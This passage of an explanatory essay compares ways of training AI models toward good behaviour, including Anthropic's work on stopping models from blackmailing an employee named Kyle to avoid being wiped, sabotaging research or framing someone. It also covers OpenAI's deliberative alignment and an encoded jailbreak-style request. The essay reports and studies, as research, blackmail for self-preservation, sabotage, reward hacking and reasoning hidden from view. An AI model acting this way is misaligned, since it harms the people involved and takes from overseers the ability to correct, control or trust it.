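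Lightman and colleagues apply the argument to written reasoning. They call step supervision "inherently safer" because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas rewarding the answer reinforces any reasoning that reaches it. Safer methods sometimes make a model less capable, which is known as an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues say the tax here is negative because their step grader also chose better solutions. But they tested the grader only on choosing among solutions, and they say it is unknown how far the result extends beyond mathematics.

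The argument also depends on whether what the model learns transfers to new tasks. Suppose a company trains a model to pay invoices, and rewards it for writing "this is over $10,000, so a manager should approve it" and then asking for approval. One model might learn that large payments need approval because mistakes are costly and hard to reverse. Another might learn only to write that sentence and ask when an invoice is over $10,000. Both models would produce identical traces throughout training. If the company later lets them issue refunds, only the first is likely to ask a manager to approve a large one.

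The endorsed reasoning also has to influence what the model does, but Yu and colleagues found that a model's answer can be determined before it starts writing its reasoning. Step rewards can't score reasoning that a model doesn't write out, and Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

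### Training against the blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic published tests that put models in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. Models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in such tests.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct this. The researchers used three tests in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average. They then trained copies of it to imitate different sets of responses.

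The researchers began with about 10,000 responses in which an AI declined to misbehave in dilemmas much like those in the tests. For a second set, they told the model that wrote the responses to think carefully about rules, honesty and human oversight, then removed this instruction before training. The AI made the same choice in both sets but explained its reasons more fully in the second. In one example, it explains that changing performance data would falsify records, objects that the comparison between two systems is unfair, and plans to raise this through the proper channels.

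The third set had a different format, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the AI for advice, so the AI has nothing to gain and takes no action. In one conversation, a security specialist for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. The AI declines to name a figure, asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, and suggests allowing fast automatic action only where it is easy to reverse.

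| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI declines and reasons about ethics | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

(The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* gives zero for the advice data, but its later figures imply about 1%.)

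The models in the last two rows scored equally on these tests but differed on a broader automated audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of those trained on dilemmas. Anthropic had used such dilemmas to train a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model Anthropic trained with the newer methods. Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train on dilemmas like those in the test, because this can remove the behaviour that the test detects without fixing much of the underlying problem.

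An earlier test result had suggested that Claude's good behaviour was tied to familiar details. In a version of the research sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Changing the name shouldn't affect the model's behaviour, just as changing the names in a word problem shouldn't affect the answer.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave and why. A language model wrote these documents as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, along with stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. The improvement persisted through further training with rewards. The 65% comes from a differently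 trained starting model and from the blackmail test alone, so these figures don't show whether documents work better than advice.

### Whether the reasons made the difference

The models in these experiments mostly learned by imitating whole responses, and nobody scored the individual steps, so the experiments didn't test step rewards. Anthropic also turned off the models' private reasoning in the dilemma and advice data, so the "reasoning" in these results is the explanation in the response. Kutasov and colleagues say that training with rewards on the same prompts had similar effects, but they don't describe rewards for each step.

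The results still resemble those of the equals-sign lessons, where the shortcut and the concept worked about equally well until the problems changed. The larger set of dilemmas and the advice data likewise produced similar scores on the original tests but different scores on the audit. Showing a model examples of an AI declining to blackmail someone is like teaching a procedure for one kind of problem, while an explanation of why blackmail is wrong could apply to many other situations.

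The clearest evidence for the value of reasons is the drop from 15% to about 3%. The two sets contained similar dilemmas, the same choice and about the same amount of text. The results were similar when Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 responses per set. But the 15% and 3% figures come from the tests that the dilemmas imitated. On the audit, even the larger set of dilemmas did worse than the advice data, so reasons alone probably don't explain why the advice carried over so well.

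Variety is one alternative explanation, since the advice covered many kinds of problem. A separate experiment suggests that variety matters. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools and longer, more varied background instructions to reward training that consisted of simple chats. The model then improved faster on the three tests, even though the tools were never useful, the users' requests stayed the same, and none of the added text explained why good behaviour is good.

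The format may matter too. Models remembered the constitution less well when Kutasov and colleagues turned their documents into questions and answers, even though the content was nearly the same. The amount of text could explain much of the documents' effect, because the blackmail rate kept falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens. But the advice data was about a twenty-eighth of the size of the larger set of dilemmas, so more text can't explain its success.

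The quality of the advice made a large difference. In the last stage of preparing it, Claude was given the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote each response. A model trained on advice that skipped this stage misbehaved 19% of the time, only slightly less than a model with no extra training. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, the recommendations or both. To find out, researchers could train one model on the finished advice and another on the same recommendations with the explanations removed.

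The advice also resembles the tests more than its format suggests. Anthropic produced it by starting with a summary of the behaviour it was worried about, an AI taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and asking for relevant principles from the constitution. The power-grid conversation is about how far people should control automated systems, which is also at issue when an AI blackmails someone to avoid a shutdown. Success on the tests is good evidence of transfer from giving advice to taking action, but weaker evidence of transfer to unrelated kinds of misbehaviour.

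A model trained on documents could learn to recite the constitution without following it. Models that remembered more of it tended to blackmail less. But they gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. In these models, knowing the principles is still partly separate from applying them, as it was in the models that could define a rhyme scheme but not complete the rhyme.

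### Other evidence on how far good behaviour carries over

By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less optimistic. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These claims come from a statement of the team's research priorities rather than a controlled comparison, though the team also investigates real cases of misbehaviour by Claude. They are compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, where some kinds of training generalized much better than others.

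OpenAI has reported broader transfer from training with rewards. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare in realistic conversations, which made up a small part of its training. On 44 of 53 other tests, including tests of deception, reward hacking and harmful advice, the model did better than one trained with the same amount of computing power but without these conversations. If the conversations had made no difference, it should have done better on only about half. However, the tests overlap in what they measure, and the count doesn't show how large the gains were.

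Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained the model only on conversations about health, and it still improved on tests of deception and reward hacking. When they instead left health and science out of the training, the model improved on health. Transfer evidently doesn't require varied subjects. It also doesn't seem to have depended on teaching principles explicitly, since the training rewarded the model for showing the traits. This counts against any simple claim that models must learn reasons before good behaviour will spread.

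Training aimed at the failures a test measures can also improve behavior outside that test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery. Each agent worked on one problem and tried to improve scores on several safety tests without making the model less capable. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Aiming at several different tests at once may make it harder for a model to succeed with a narrow routine than in Anthropic's first attempt to stop blackmail, which used dilemmas that all had a similar structure.

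### Training models to reason from written rules

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its o-series reasoning models, is the closest that a major developer has come to publicly combining these ideas with supervision of a model's private reasoning. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes starting with a model trained to be helpful but without any safety data. OpenAI gives this model a request and the relevant safety rules, and the model writes a reasoning trace that refers to the rules, and then a response. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompt and trains the model to imitate the trace and the response, so it has to learn the rules and how to apply them. In a final stage, a second model that can see the rules supplies rewards.

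In one example, a user sends an encoded message asking for the best untraceable payment method for their pornographic website, so that the police can't find them. OpenAI's model o1 decodes the message, recalls the rule against helping people evade the law, and refuses. A model that had learned only to refuse requests containing certain words might have missed the encoded request. This is still fairly near transfer, because the rule applies as soon as the model has decoded the message.

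OpenAI describes the method as a mixture of process and outcome supervision, but the process part trains the model to imitate whole traces rather than rewarding each step. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes the final-stage rewards as feedback on the model's outputs. Scoring the trace too warrants caution, because rewarding how reasoning looks can make it less informative about what a model will do.

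OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o and other models at resisting attempts to trick it, and that it refused fewer harmless requests. OpenAI also says the training generalized strongly to unfamiliar safety scenarios, but the announcement gives no figures for this. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the rules, because o1 was a stronger reasoner than GPT-4o and reasoned before answering.

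Later work has tried the method on student models that imitate the reasoning of a different, often larger, teacher model. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses on the training prompts. It attributed unsafe behaviour after such training to the student's base model, which suggests that a model can learn to reason from safety rules and still retain some of its earlier unsafe behaviour.

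A direct test would train three copies of one model on the same requests. Researchers would reward the first copy for the right response, reward the second for each sound step in applying the rules, and train the third to imitate explanations of why the rules exist. They could then compare the copies on requests the rules don't cover and on requests where following a rule literally would defeat its purpose.
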